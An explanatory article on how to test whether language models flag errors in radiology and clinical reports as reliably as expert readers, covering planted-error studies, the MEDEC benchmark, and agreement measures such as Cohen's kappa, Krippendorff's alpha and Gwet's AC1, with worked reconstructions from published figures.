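# How to test whether a language model finds errors in clinical reports as reliably as expert readers

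## Reports, errors and what a reliable flag would be

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can proofread clinical documents. Given the text of a radiology report, a model lists suspected errors, called flags, usually with a short explanation of each. Doctors who act on flags need to know how far to trust them, and the published tests disagree. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, caught 88% of the errors that a radiologist had deliberately put into reports. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, judged a later OpenAI model and an open one from Meta much more harshly. The difference may come partly from the models and partly from what each test counted as finding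 an error.

### How a report is made and how it goes wrong

A radiologist reads a set of images (an X-ray, an ultrasound, a CT or MRI scan) and writes a report for the doctor who ordered them. The body of the report has two main parts. In the findings, the radiologist describes what the images show, structure by structure, with measurements. The impression is a short conclusion with the likely diagnosis and often advice on the next step, and a busy referring doctor may read little else. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a doctor in training) often writes the draft, and an attending (a fully qualified radiologist) then corrects and signs it.

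That second look takes time. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a multicentre evaluation. A hospital that keeps the versions from before and after review also has a record of what reviewers changed. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) drew on 4,480 reports with such records.

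Breast imaging adds a code to the prose. Under the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) of the American College of Radiology, the radiologist assigns each examination a category from 0 to 6:

- 0: incomplete, more images needed
- 1: negative
- 2: benign finding
- 3: probably benign, with at most a 2% chance of cancer; usually a repeat examination after some months
- 4: suspicious; usually a biopsy
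- 5: highly suggestive of cancer, with a likelihood of at least 95%
- 6: cancer that a biopsy has already proved

The category largely determines what happens to the patient, so typing a 2 instead of a 4 can mean nobody orders the biopsy. A proofreader can catch that slip by comparing the number with the description above it. Choosing between a 3 and a 4 for a borderline mass takes judgement, and two good radiologists may differ.

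Salam and colleagues sorted the common errors into five types. Typographical errors include words that speech-recognition software transcribes wrongly, since many radiologists dictate. Numerical errors include swapped digits, misplaced decimal marks and wrong units. The third type is a contradiction between findings and impression, such as a lesion described as left-sided in one and right-sided in the other. The fourth is a word missing from or added to the impression that changes its meaning, as when "no fracture" becomes "fracture". The fifth, interpretation errors, covers abnormalities that the radiologist under-read or attributed to the wrong cause.

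Estimates of how often reports contain errors depend on what counts as an error. In their review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the error rate in radiology reports at 3 to 5%, hardly changed in decades. The Chinese multicentre evaluation gives rates as high as 15 to 20%, but only 3 to 5% of those errors pose a real risk of delayed diagnosis or harm. By those figures, at most one report in a hundred contains a dangerous error.

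### What a model can find without the images

Most of the models in this literature read only text, which limits the errors they can find. Some errors are visible in the text, such as a cyst that measures 9 mm in the findings and 9 cm in the impression, or a BI-RADS 2 given to a spiky, irregular mass. But neither a person nor a model can find a lung nodule that the radiologist never noticed, or a kidney stone that the report places on the wrong side throughout, without opening the scan. A reader with medical knowledge can suspect a third kind of error from the text, such as a diagnosis that does not fit the findings, or a report that never mentions the pulmonary arteries when the referring doctor asked about a clot in the lungs. A model can raise that suspicion too, but someone still has to look at the images.

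The results of Salam and colleagues are consistent with this. Across the four models they tested, all 2024 versions, the detection rate was 88% for numerical errors and 70% for interpretation errors. Even the 70% somewhat overstates how well a text-only reader finds interpretation errors, because the rate covers only the errors the testers chose to include, and the models can only have caught those that left some trace in the wording.

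Evidence from ordinary clinical notes suggests that giving a checking model access to the source helps less than one might expect. Many clinics now use AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The usual automatic check is a second model that compares the note with the transcript, which plays roughly the same role as the scan does for a radiology report. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such checkers on 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a sound note and a version of it with a single error. It measured how often a checker scored the flawed note lower, where 0.5 is chance. Eight checker designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission, even though the missing fact was in the transcript.

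Rewording the instructions did not help much. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two versions still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones. Physicians may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewing doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors.

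### The four outcomes of a flag

A report may or may not contain an error, and a model may or may not flag it. In an invented example, a model checks 1,000 reports, 100 of which contain an error.

| | Report has an error | Report is error-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 80 true positives | 90 false positives | 170 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 830 |
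| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true errors that the model flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of error-free reports that it does not flag (810 out of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flags that are right (80 out of 170, or 47%), so more than half of the flags in this example waste the time of the radiologist who receives them. PPV also falls as errors become rarer, even if the model stays the same. Accuracy, the share of all reports that the model classifies correctly, is 89% here, slightly lower than the 90% that a model would score if it never flagged anything.

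All of these figures depend on a reference standard, which is the set of labels a study treats as the truth about which reports contain errors. They also depend on whether the study counts individual errors or whole reports. Salam and colleagues counted individual errors, 397 in 100 reports. A study that counts whole reports can credit a model with a true positive when it flags a faulty report for the wrong reason.

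### MEDEC, a test on clinical notes

Outside radiology, researchers have tested many models on *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of errors in clinical notes. It contains 3,848 texts, each either correct or with exactly one error of diagnosis, management, treatment, drug choice or causal organism. Of these, 3,360 come from medical exam questions, into which annotators wrote either the right answer or a wrong one. The other 488 are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems. Medical students inserted errors in half of these notes. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note so that a reader could detect it from the text.

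Two doctors did the same task on 569 of the 925 test notes without seeing the answers. This is a small reader study. In a reader study, several readers judge the same cases independently, and the researchers compare each reader with the reference standard, the other readers, or both. Radiologists have long tested imaging methods and detection software this way.

The doctors correctly judged whether a note contained an error in 79.6% and 71.6% of cases, compared with 70.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time. The doctors and the model were nearly equal at identifying the faulty sentence, with the doctors scoring 65.9% and 66.8% and the model 65.6%.

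But accuracy alone leaves out a lot. The counts below are calculated from the recall and accuracy figures that Ben Abacha and colleagues published for two models from autumn 2024.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty notes flagged, of 475 | 297 | 452 |
| Correct notes flagged, of 450 | 98 | 278 |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 95% |
| Specificity | 78% | 38% |
| PPV | 75% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 67% |

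OpenAI's o1-preview missed almost no errors, but it also flagged most of the correct notes. It still scores higher on F1, at 0.75 against 0.68. F1 is a popular score that takes the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV and leaves out true negatives.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026) extended this point in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. If half of the notes are faulty, a program that flags every note has a sensitivity of 1, a PPV of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, even though it cannot tell good notes from bad. So they paired each faulty note with its correct version and gave credit only when a model flagged the faulty note and cleared the correct one. Flipping a coin would get 25% of pairs right, and 13 of 15 open-weight models scored lower than that. Google's small Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the faulty notes but cleared only 7% of the correct ones. The proprietary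 GPT-5 mini, which they tested only on MEDEC's exam-based notes, got 42% of pairs right. Even when models flagged both notes in a pair from that set, they cited the faulty sentence in the faulty note 70% of the time on average.

Scores on MEDEC have risen since. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, measured GPT-5 at 66.9% accuracy with the benchmark's own instructions. They then had a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions based on mistakes on training notes, and GPT-5 reached 78.5%, which is between the two doctors' scores and close to the better one. That gain of nearly 12 points is larger than the gap between the doctors, so any score reflects both the model and its prompt. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, raised a model's score from 69.6% to 77.0% by having two copies of it check each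 note and a third settle their disagreements.

The evidence for the models of late 2026 is less direct. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested GPT-6.1-Sol, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on ten document-sorting tasks, one of which draws partly on MEDEC. On samples of 100 documents, half of them targets, the models averaged an F1 of 93 to 94% across all ten tasks. Most of the tasks concern law, code and fact-checking, so this average is not a MEDEC score, but it suggests that the figures from 2024 and 2025 understate what current models can do. The same models did far worse on collections of thousands of documents in which only about 5% were targets. The best of them, Opus 5.5, averaged 64.4%.

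### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a proofreading model reliable may mean that its flags are correct, that it agrees with expert readers, or that it gives the same answer twice. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. In tests by Myles and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.0% on the exam-based notes, not much better than chance, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point over three runs. Even a steady score does not prove that the model flagged the same notes each time. Agreement does not prove correctness either, because two radiologists who trained in the same department may share a habit and make the same mistake.

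Whether a flag counts as correct often depends on agreement among experts. In *RadCLARE*, a study of a checker built on an older and smaller kind of language model, experts marked up errors in 1,000 Chinese radiology reports. Their agreement on where the errors were was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The checker found 437 of the 506 errors in the reference standard, a sensitivity of 86%, but the experts had not fully agreed on the labels used to calculate that figure.

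Researchers differ over what the right test is. Salam and colleagues plant errors and count how many the model finds, as Gertz and colleagues did earlier with GPT-4 and 200 reports. This method is attractive because the right answers are known in advance. Researchers who start from the reader study would test whether the model agrees with a panel of radiologists about as well as the panel's members agree with one another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, focus on false alarms, which in routine use can far outnumber the few flags worth reading. Researchers who count planted errors would consider o1-preview excellent for its 95% sensitivity on MEDEC, while those who focus on false alarms would consider it close to useless because it raised 278 of them.

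## How agreement between readers is measured

Every test of a proofreading model compares two sets of labels, either a model's and a radiologist's or two radiologists'. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of labels that match. But when errors are rare, this percentage can be very high even for a model that finds none of them. Statisticians have proposed several corrections, which can give very different results on the same data.

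In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and four attendings at New York University judged 100 breast imaging reports that residents had drafted. Among other things, they assessed whether the BI-RADS category in each draft fitted the resident's own description of the images. The study's term for a mismatch is "inconsistent diagnosis". The attendings split two against two on six reports. On the other 94, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 90.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.615.

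### The table behind the percentages

Those two figures do not show how many of GPT-4o's flags were correct. Calculating that requires the four counts in a two-by-two table, and the published percentages are just precise enough to recover them.

Agreement of 90.4% on 94 reports means 85 matches and 9 mismatches. Kappa also depends on how many of the matches are reports that both sides flagged, rather than reports that neither flagged, and on which side flagged each mismatched report. Only four of the possible tables of these counts give a kappa that rounds to 0.615. In each of them, one kind of match accounts for 76 reports and the other for 9, and one side flagged 8 of the mismatched reports while the other flagged 1. GPT-4o flagged 20 of the full 100 reports, so it flagged between 14 and 20 of these 94, and only one of the four tables fits that range.

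| Reconstructed counts | Attending majority: error | Attending majority: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flags it | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-4o does not flag it | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 10 | 84 | 94 |

This reconstruction is based on rounded figures. The article gives the attendings' flag rate as 15%, whereas 10 out of 94 is 11%, but the 15% most likely means 60 of the 400 votes that four attendings cast on 100 reports. The article's rates for the other two error types, 33.5% and 38.75%, support this reading because they are exact shares of 400 and cannot be shares of the 95 and 92 reports in question.

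### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the number of matches divided by the number of reports. For GPT-4o and the attending majority, it is (9 + 76) / 94, or 90.4%. A system that never flagged anything would match the majority on the 84 reports without an error, or 89.4%, which is only one report fewer than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o is more useful than that, since it caught 9 of the 10 errors that the majority saw. But the majority agreed with only 9 of its 17 flags, a PPV of 53%, so a resident who received these flags would find that the attendings rejected nearly half.

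Seventeen flags are too few to pin that figure down. Wilson's method gives a confidence interval that works well for small samples. For a share p of n cases, the limits of the 95% interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 9/17 and n = 17, the interval for PPV runs from 31% to 74%, so the results are compatible with a tool whose flags are mostly wrong or mostly right. The interval for recall, based on 9 of 10 errors found, is 60% to 98%. The six tied reports add a little more doubt. GPT-4o must have flagged three of them, so its PPV over all 20 flags could be anywhere from 45%, if those three flags were all wrong, to 60%, if they were all right.

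### Cohen's kappa

Two readers who flagged reports at random would still agree on some of them. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, and Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review the many extensions that followed. Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two readers would match if each kept their own flag rate but assigned flags at random. GPT-4o flagged 17 of the 94 reports and the attending majority flagged 10. By chance, they would both flag a report with probability (17/94) × (10/94), or 1.9%, and both leave it unflagged with probability (77/94) × (84/94), or 73.2%. Chance agreement is the sum, 75.1%. Observed agreement was 90.4%, so kappa is (0.904 − 0.751) / (1 − 0.751) = 0.615.

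Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance was achieved. Chance alone would produce about 70.6 matching reports, which leaves 23.4 more possible matches. GPT-4o achieved 14.4 of these, or 61.5%. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. The system that never flags anything scores exactly 0 because chance alone predicts its 84 matches, whereas percent agreement gives it credit for them.

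### Panels of more than two readers

Cohen's formula handles two readers at a time. In 1971 Joseph Fleiss published a version for any number of readers, building on an older coefficient by William Scott. To estimate chance agreement, Cohen's formula uses each reader's own flag rate, whereas Scott's and Fleiss' pool all the labels and use one rate for every reader. On the reconstructed table, the pooled rate is 27 flags out of 188 labels, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.611, compared with 0.615 for Cohen's.

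With a larger panel, Fleiss' kappa looks at every pair of readers on every report. The four attendings show how this works, because the published figures also allow a reconstruction of their votes. It has to contain 60 votes for an error, six ties and ten reports with a majority for an error, and it has to reproduce the agreement that Verdone and colleagues published for the attendings, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.648. One distribution does all of this:

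| Attendings who saw an error | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports (reconstructed) | 9 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 75 |

Four readers form six pairs. No pairs disagree on a unanimous report, three disagree on a three-to-one split, and four disagree on a tie. For 100 reports with 10 three-to-one splits and 6 ties, 10 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 54 of the 600 pairs disagree, so observed agreement is 91%. With a pooled flag rate of 15%, chance agreement is 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5%. Fleiss' kappa is then (0.910 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.647.

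Klaus Krippendorff, who studied how researchers code texts, started from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement among the attendings is 54/600, or 9%. Expected disagreement is the chance that two votes drawn at random without replacement from all 400 differ, which is (2 × 60 × 340) / (400 × 399), or 25.6%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.090/0.256 = 0.648. For yes-or-no labels, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only because kappa draws with replacement, and this matters only in small samples. In the table comparing GPT-4o with the majority, alpha is 0.613.

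Researchers choose Krippendorff's alpha mainly because it works with missing labels. If a reader skips a report, the calculation still compares the remaining labels in pairs. It weights each report by its number of labels and excludes reports with only one.

### Why kappa falls when errors are rare

In Verdone and colleagues' results, kappa differed between two types of error even though percent agreement was almost the same. An inconsistent finding appears in either the resident's draft or the attending's final report, but not both. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 90.5% of 95 reports for inconsistent findings and on 90.4% of 94 for inconsistent diagnoses, with nine mismatches each time, but kappa was 0.790 for findings and 0.615 for diagnoses.

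This is because the attendings voted "inconsistent" more often for findings (33.5% of votes) than for diagnoses (15%). When one label dominates, readers agree more often by chance, which leaves less possible agreement above chance. Chance agreement was about 55% for findings and 75% for diagnoses, so the same nine mismatches take up a larger share of the possible agreement above chance for diagnoses.

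The next table is for a hypothetical model with the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (90.5%) that GPT-4o showed against the majority. Only the share of reports that contain an error changes.

| Reports with an error | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10.6% (as reconstructed) | 90% | 0.62 | 53% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.44 | 33% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 9% |

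Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derived the general rule under two simplifying assumptions. Each reader is as good at recognising errors as at recognising error-free reports, and the two readers' correct answers are independent. Let a and b be the readers' probabilities of being right and P the prevalence. Then

kappa = K / (K + half the rate of disagreement), where K = (2a − 1)(2b − 1) × P(1 − P).

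The rate of disagreement depends only on the readers' skill, but kappa also depends on P, the share of reports that contain an error. As errors become rarer, P(1 − P) shrinks towards zero, and kappa shrinks with it. For readers who do better than chance, kappa is highest when half of the reports contain an error.

Gwet regards this as a defect, because two readers of unchanged skill get a lower kappa when the mix of reports changes. The objection is fair for comparisons across studies, since a kappa from a test set in which half of the reports are faulty is not comparable with one from routine reports. Within one study, however, the fall in kappa is informative. In the last row of the table, ten out of eleven flags are false, and a measure that still came out at 0.80 would mislead anyone who had to act on them.

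Two readers can agree on most reports and still have a low kappa. In *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists independently graded 100 chest X-ray reports from a report-writing system. When they sorted the reports by the risk that errors posed to the patient, they agreed on 55%, with a kappa of 0.303. When they graded errors in a shortened version that listed only abnormal findings, they agreed on 79%, but kappa was only 0.095. Most of the shortened reports had no errors, so the radiologists could reach 79% largely by agreeing that those reports were error-free.

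The same radiologists also judged whether the shortened reports were safe. They agreed on every one and used only one label, so kappa was undefined. Observed and chance agreement were both 100%, which makes the formula divide zero by zero. (If readers agree every time but use both labels, kappa is 1.) Alpha is undefined for the same reason. It is reasonable that the results table gives no value, because readers who never see an unsafe report have not shown whether they would recognise one.

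### Gwet's AC1

Gwet addressed the problem with a new coefficient, AC1, which has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that a reader either knows the right label and gives it, or picks at random. If at least one of two readers is guessing, they will agree half of the time. Nobody can observe how often readers guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are spread over the two categories. The estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of flags. It is 1 when half of the labels are flags and 0 when none are. Chance agreement is half of this estimate, 2p(1 − p), so it cannot exceed 50%.

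On the reconstructed table, p is 27/188, or 14.4%. Chance agreement is then 24.6%, and AC1 is (0.904 − 0.246) / (1 − 0.246) = 0.873. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) recommend AC1 over kappa for its properties, using the example of three evaluators judging 57 clinical trials.

A system that never flags anything scores slightly higher on AC1 than GPT-4o (0.882 versus 0.873), even though it finds no errors. It matches the majority on 84 reports, and the pooled share of flags is 10/188, all of them from the attendings.

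The cause is the estimate of chance agreement. Vach and Gerke (2023) point out that AC1 uses an expected rate of disagreement where kappa uses an expected rate of agreement. AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool differ. On the same table, Fleiss' estimate of chance agreement is 75.4% and Gwet's is 24.6%. The two estimates always add up to 100% when there are only two possible labels. So for a fixed rate of agreement, AC1 rises as errors become rarer. For the model in the prevalence table, AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.89 while PPV falls from 90% to 9%.

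Gwet's model of guessing also fits proofreading badly. A reader who is unsure whether a report contains a rare error usually leaves it unflagged, rather than flagging it or not with equal probability. Gwet acknowledges that random ratings may not always split evenly. But a system that never flags anything is not guessing in Gwet's sense, even though its ratings do not depend on what the reports contain.

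In Gwet's leading example, two readers sort 125 people by whether they have some trait. Both readers put the same 118 people in the common category. Of the remaining seven, one reader puts two in the rare category and the other reader puts the other five there. Agreement is 94.4%, Scott's coefficient is −0.03, and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet finds the negative value counterintuitive because such readers ought to count as reliable. That view is reasonable if the two categories matter equally. But if the rare category is "this report contains an error", the readers have not agreed on a single error, and a value near zero describes their agreement better. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, a comparison of agreement measures, finds that AC1 is very close to plain percent agreement when readers agree on only one of the two labels.

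AC1 is steadier than kappa, and it is defined even when all labels are the same, in which case it equals 1. But when errors are rare, it does this by removing most of the correction for chance agreement that makes kappa useful, which hides the difficulty of measuring agreement on rare errors.

### Positive and negative agreement

There is a simpler remedy, which is to report agreement on errors and on error-free reports separately. Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein, who described the paradoxes of kappa in 1990, recommended it. The formulas need only the counts:

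- positive agreement = 2 × both flag / (2 × both flag + mismatches)
- negative agreement = 2 × neither flags / (2 × neither flags + mismatches)

Positive agreement between GPT-4o and the attending majority is 18/27, or 67%, and negative agreement is 152/161, or 94%. The system that never flags anything has the same negative agreement to the nearest tenth of a percent, but its positive agreement is zero.

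| Measure | GPT-4o | A system that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90.4% | 89.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.615 | 0 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.611 | −0.056 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.613 | −0.051 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Positive agreement | 66.7% | 0% |
| Negative agreement | 94.4% | 94.4% |

When one side serves as the reference standard, positive agreement equals F1. It therefore shares the weakness Zhang and Beheshti found: a system that flags everything still scores above zero, though only 19% here.

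None of the measures in the table distinguishes false alarms from missed errors. GPT-4o raised eight false alarms and missed one error. If it had raised one false alarm and missed eight errors, every figure in its column would be the same, but its PPV would be 90% and its recall 53%, and a doctor would use it very differently. Readers can calculate all of these measures if a study publishes the four counts.

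### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Many articles translate kappa into words. Verdone and colleagues call 0.615 "substantial" agreement and the 0.550 for a third type of error, inconsistent descriptions, "moderate". The words come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, a paper on statistical methods that offered these labels:

| Kappa | Label |
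|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch labelled ranges of kappa so that they could describe agreement consistently in one worked example. In it, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients into four grades of diagnostic certainty for multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 48% of 69 from New Orleans. Their kappas, calculated from the published tables, were 0.21 and 0.30, both labelled "fair". Landis and Koch called the cut-offs "clearly arbitrary" and did not base them on data about patients or the consequences of disagreement.

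The result from New York shows how little can be concluded from the labels. If GPT-4o had flagged one more error-free report, its kappa would have been 0.586, and the agreement would have been "moderate". Verdone and colleagues give the kappa a 95% confidence interval of 0.356 to 0.825, a range that extends from "fair" to "almost perfect".

The choice of coefficient can also change the label a result gets on the Landis and Koch scale. GPT-4o's AC1 of 0.873 would count as "almost perfect". In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which used diagnoses of personality disorders, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for the same diagnoses of the same patients. A 2025 review for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advises against using the scale for AC1.

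Researchers still apply the scale to statistics other than kappa. Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multiple Input Strategies of Large Language Models for Gallbladder Polyps*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same questions three times to measure how consistent their answers were. They used the same cut-offs for kappa, a correlation coefficient and Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings. But three unrelated rankings have a W of one third on average, which the scale labels "fair".

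The statistics text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives no universal cut-off for acceptable kappa, because how much agreement is enough depends on how the assessment will be used. For example, a wrong flag in a weekly teaching summary wastes a minute of a resident's time, but the same flag does more harm if it delays a report that a surgeon is waiting for, even though kappa is the same in both cases.

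## The case for testing on planted errors

Kappa and related statistics compare one set of opinions with another, but readers can agree and all be wrong. A tester who plants an error knows it is there without relying on anyone's opinion. For example, the tester changes "left" to "right" in an impression, records the change, and checks whether the model finds it. After 100 such changes, sensitivity is the proportion that the model found.

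Planting errors also gets around the shortage of real errors with known answers, since hospitals rarely label the errors in their reports. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, set aside 3,000 reports on cancer scans from Oxford as a test set and found that only seven had a later note from a clinician documenting an error. They made 8,500 faulty versions by altering the same reports.

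Planting errors also lets the tester choose how many of each type to include. If one report in a hundred contains a dangerous error, a random sample of 1,000 reports has about ten, which is too few to compare how often readers catch left-right confusions and wrong units. A tester can plant 100 of each and give the same reports to radiologists and to current and future models.

These arguments hold even if planted errors don't closely resemble real ones. A model that misses a plain contradiction in a test will probably also miss it in a hospital, so a poor score is a warning even though a good score may not carry over to practice.

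### How testers plant errors and check them

The most careful method is to plant errors by hand. In the study by Salam and colleagues, a resident inserted up to seven errors per report, and board-certified radiologists then decided together which ones to keep. Three readers also searched the texts for errors that nobody had planted. Without that search, a model that found a real error in the original report would be penalized for a false alarm. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, with 127 errors in 100 Chinese reports and at most two in each.

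Warr and colleagues instead used a program that swapped words from fixed lists (left and right, upper and lower, mild and severe) or replaced the whole conclusion with another patient's. The program changed only the conclusion, so the findings still contained the evidence a reader needed to detect the error. Ben Abacha and colleagues also required the errors in MEDEC's real notes to be detectable from the text.

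Fixed lists also have a weakness, because a checker can learn them. Warr and colleagues tried a crude program that looked only for clashing keywords and for conclusions that shared few words with the findings. It caught 59.9% of the errors but also flagged 23.4% of the sound reports. Small language models that they trained on planted errors did much better than any large model given only a prompt. But when the training errors left out certain word pairs, such as "mild" and "severe", the small models' detection rate for errors with those words fell by 1.5 to 25.9 percentage points.

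The cheapest way to plant errors is to have a language model write them. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write faulty versions of 307 real chest X-ray reports, and GPT-4 was also among the models they tested. The dataset *ReXErr-v1* contains model-written errors for most of MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-ray reports.

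Errors planted by a model need checking. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), clinicians reviewed a sample of them and found one "faulty" report that was identical to the original. In another, the model had only changed "In comparison with" to "Compared with". A proofreader that correctly flags nothing in such a report is scored as having missed an error.

Even a real change to a report may not matter to the patient. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) had a leading commercial model rewrite each of 100 CT reports three times, adding up to seven errors per version, all intended to be clinically significant. Radiologists who did not know what the model had planted compared each version with the original and rated only 29% of the errors they noticed as likely to change the patient's management or follow-up. Some of those errors may have been introduced by accident during the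 rewriting, but there is still a wide gap between the significance intended and the significance radiologists found.

### GPT-4 against six radiologists

Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They took 200 reports from one institution and planted 150 errors in 100 of them. These were missing words, added words, misspellings, left-right confusions and other mistakes. Two senior radiologists, two attendings, two residents and GPT-4 then looked for the errors.

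GPT-4 found 124 of the 150 errors, or 82.7%. The senior radiologists averaged 89.3%, while the attendings and the residents each averaged 80.0%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, compared with 25.1 seconds for the fastest radiologist. The Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal, titled its account of the study *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024).

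"Matches" here means that the study found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 and the average at any grade. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's rate runs from 75.8% to 87.9%, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points. The two senior radiologists also differed widely. One found 142 errors (94.7%), significantly more than GPT-4. Their average was 89.3%, so the other must have found 126, only two more than GPT-4. With two readers at each grade, the study provides little evidence about senior radiologists in general.

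The overall rate also doesn't show GPT-4's weakness on a dangerous type of error. *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* (Hall, 2024) reports that GPT-4 caught 78% of the confusions between left and right, compared with 91% for senior radiologists and 89% for residents.

Half of the reports had no planted errors, so the study could also measure false alarms. But the article's abstract gives only detection rates, reading times and costs, and neither the society's account nor Hall's gives a false-alarm rate.

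Shen and colleagues tested people and models on the same 100 reports, 50 of which contained a total of 64 errors. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, found 60.9% of the errors, and six radiologists found between 35.9% and 73.4%. The model raised a false alarm on 4% of the reports and the radiologists on 2 to 8%.

When the prompt also included six example reports, DeepSeek-R1 found 84.4% of the errors and its false alarm rate rose only to 5%. Shen and colleagues compared this version with another six radiologists, who found between 51.6% and 93.8% of the errors. Much of the model's gain came from omissions, of which it found 3 out of 12 without the examples and all 12 with them. The examples may have made the model better at proofreading, or they may mainly have shown it what these testers meant by an omission.

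GPT-4 compared even more favorably with human readers on head CT reports. It found 89% of factual errors, such as wrong measurements, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Shen and colleagues report a range of 33% to 69% for the human readers in that study.

### Open and closed models

Many hospitals cannot send patient data to an outside company, so they need a model that runs on their own computers. Salam and colleagues therefore compared two closed OpenAI models with two open ones on 120 reports, of which 100 contained planted errors and 20 were clean. GPT-4o found 88% of the errors and GPT-4 found 83%. Of the open models, Meta's Llama 3 70B found 79% and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B found 73%. The difference between GPT-4 and Llama 3 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). No radiologists took the test for comparison.

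The four models raised one false alarm in a total of 80 checks of clean reports, when Llama 3 wrongly objected to the lower end of a spinal fusion. Salam and colleagues did not count advice as a false alarm if the model presented it as a suggestion, such as measuring a hernia in more than one plane, though a radiologist would still have to read it.

Twenty clean reports are also too few to show that any one model has a low false-alarm rate. GPT-4o flagged none of them, but the 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 20 extends to 16%. A model that flags 5% of clean reports would still flag none in a set of 20 about 36% of the time.

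GPT-4o did far worse in the first round of the study by Shen and colleagues, which used 100 altered and 100 clean reports. It found 33.1% of the errors, half of its flags were wrong, and it raised false alarms on 21% of the reports. The two tests differed in language, prompt, types of error and number of errors per report. The altered reports in the German test had a median of four errors each. Planted errors give an exact score on a particular test set, but that doesn't make scores from different test sets comparable.

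### Impossible statements and bad recommendations

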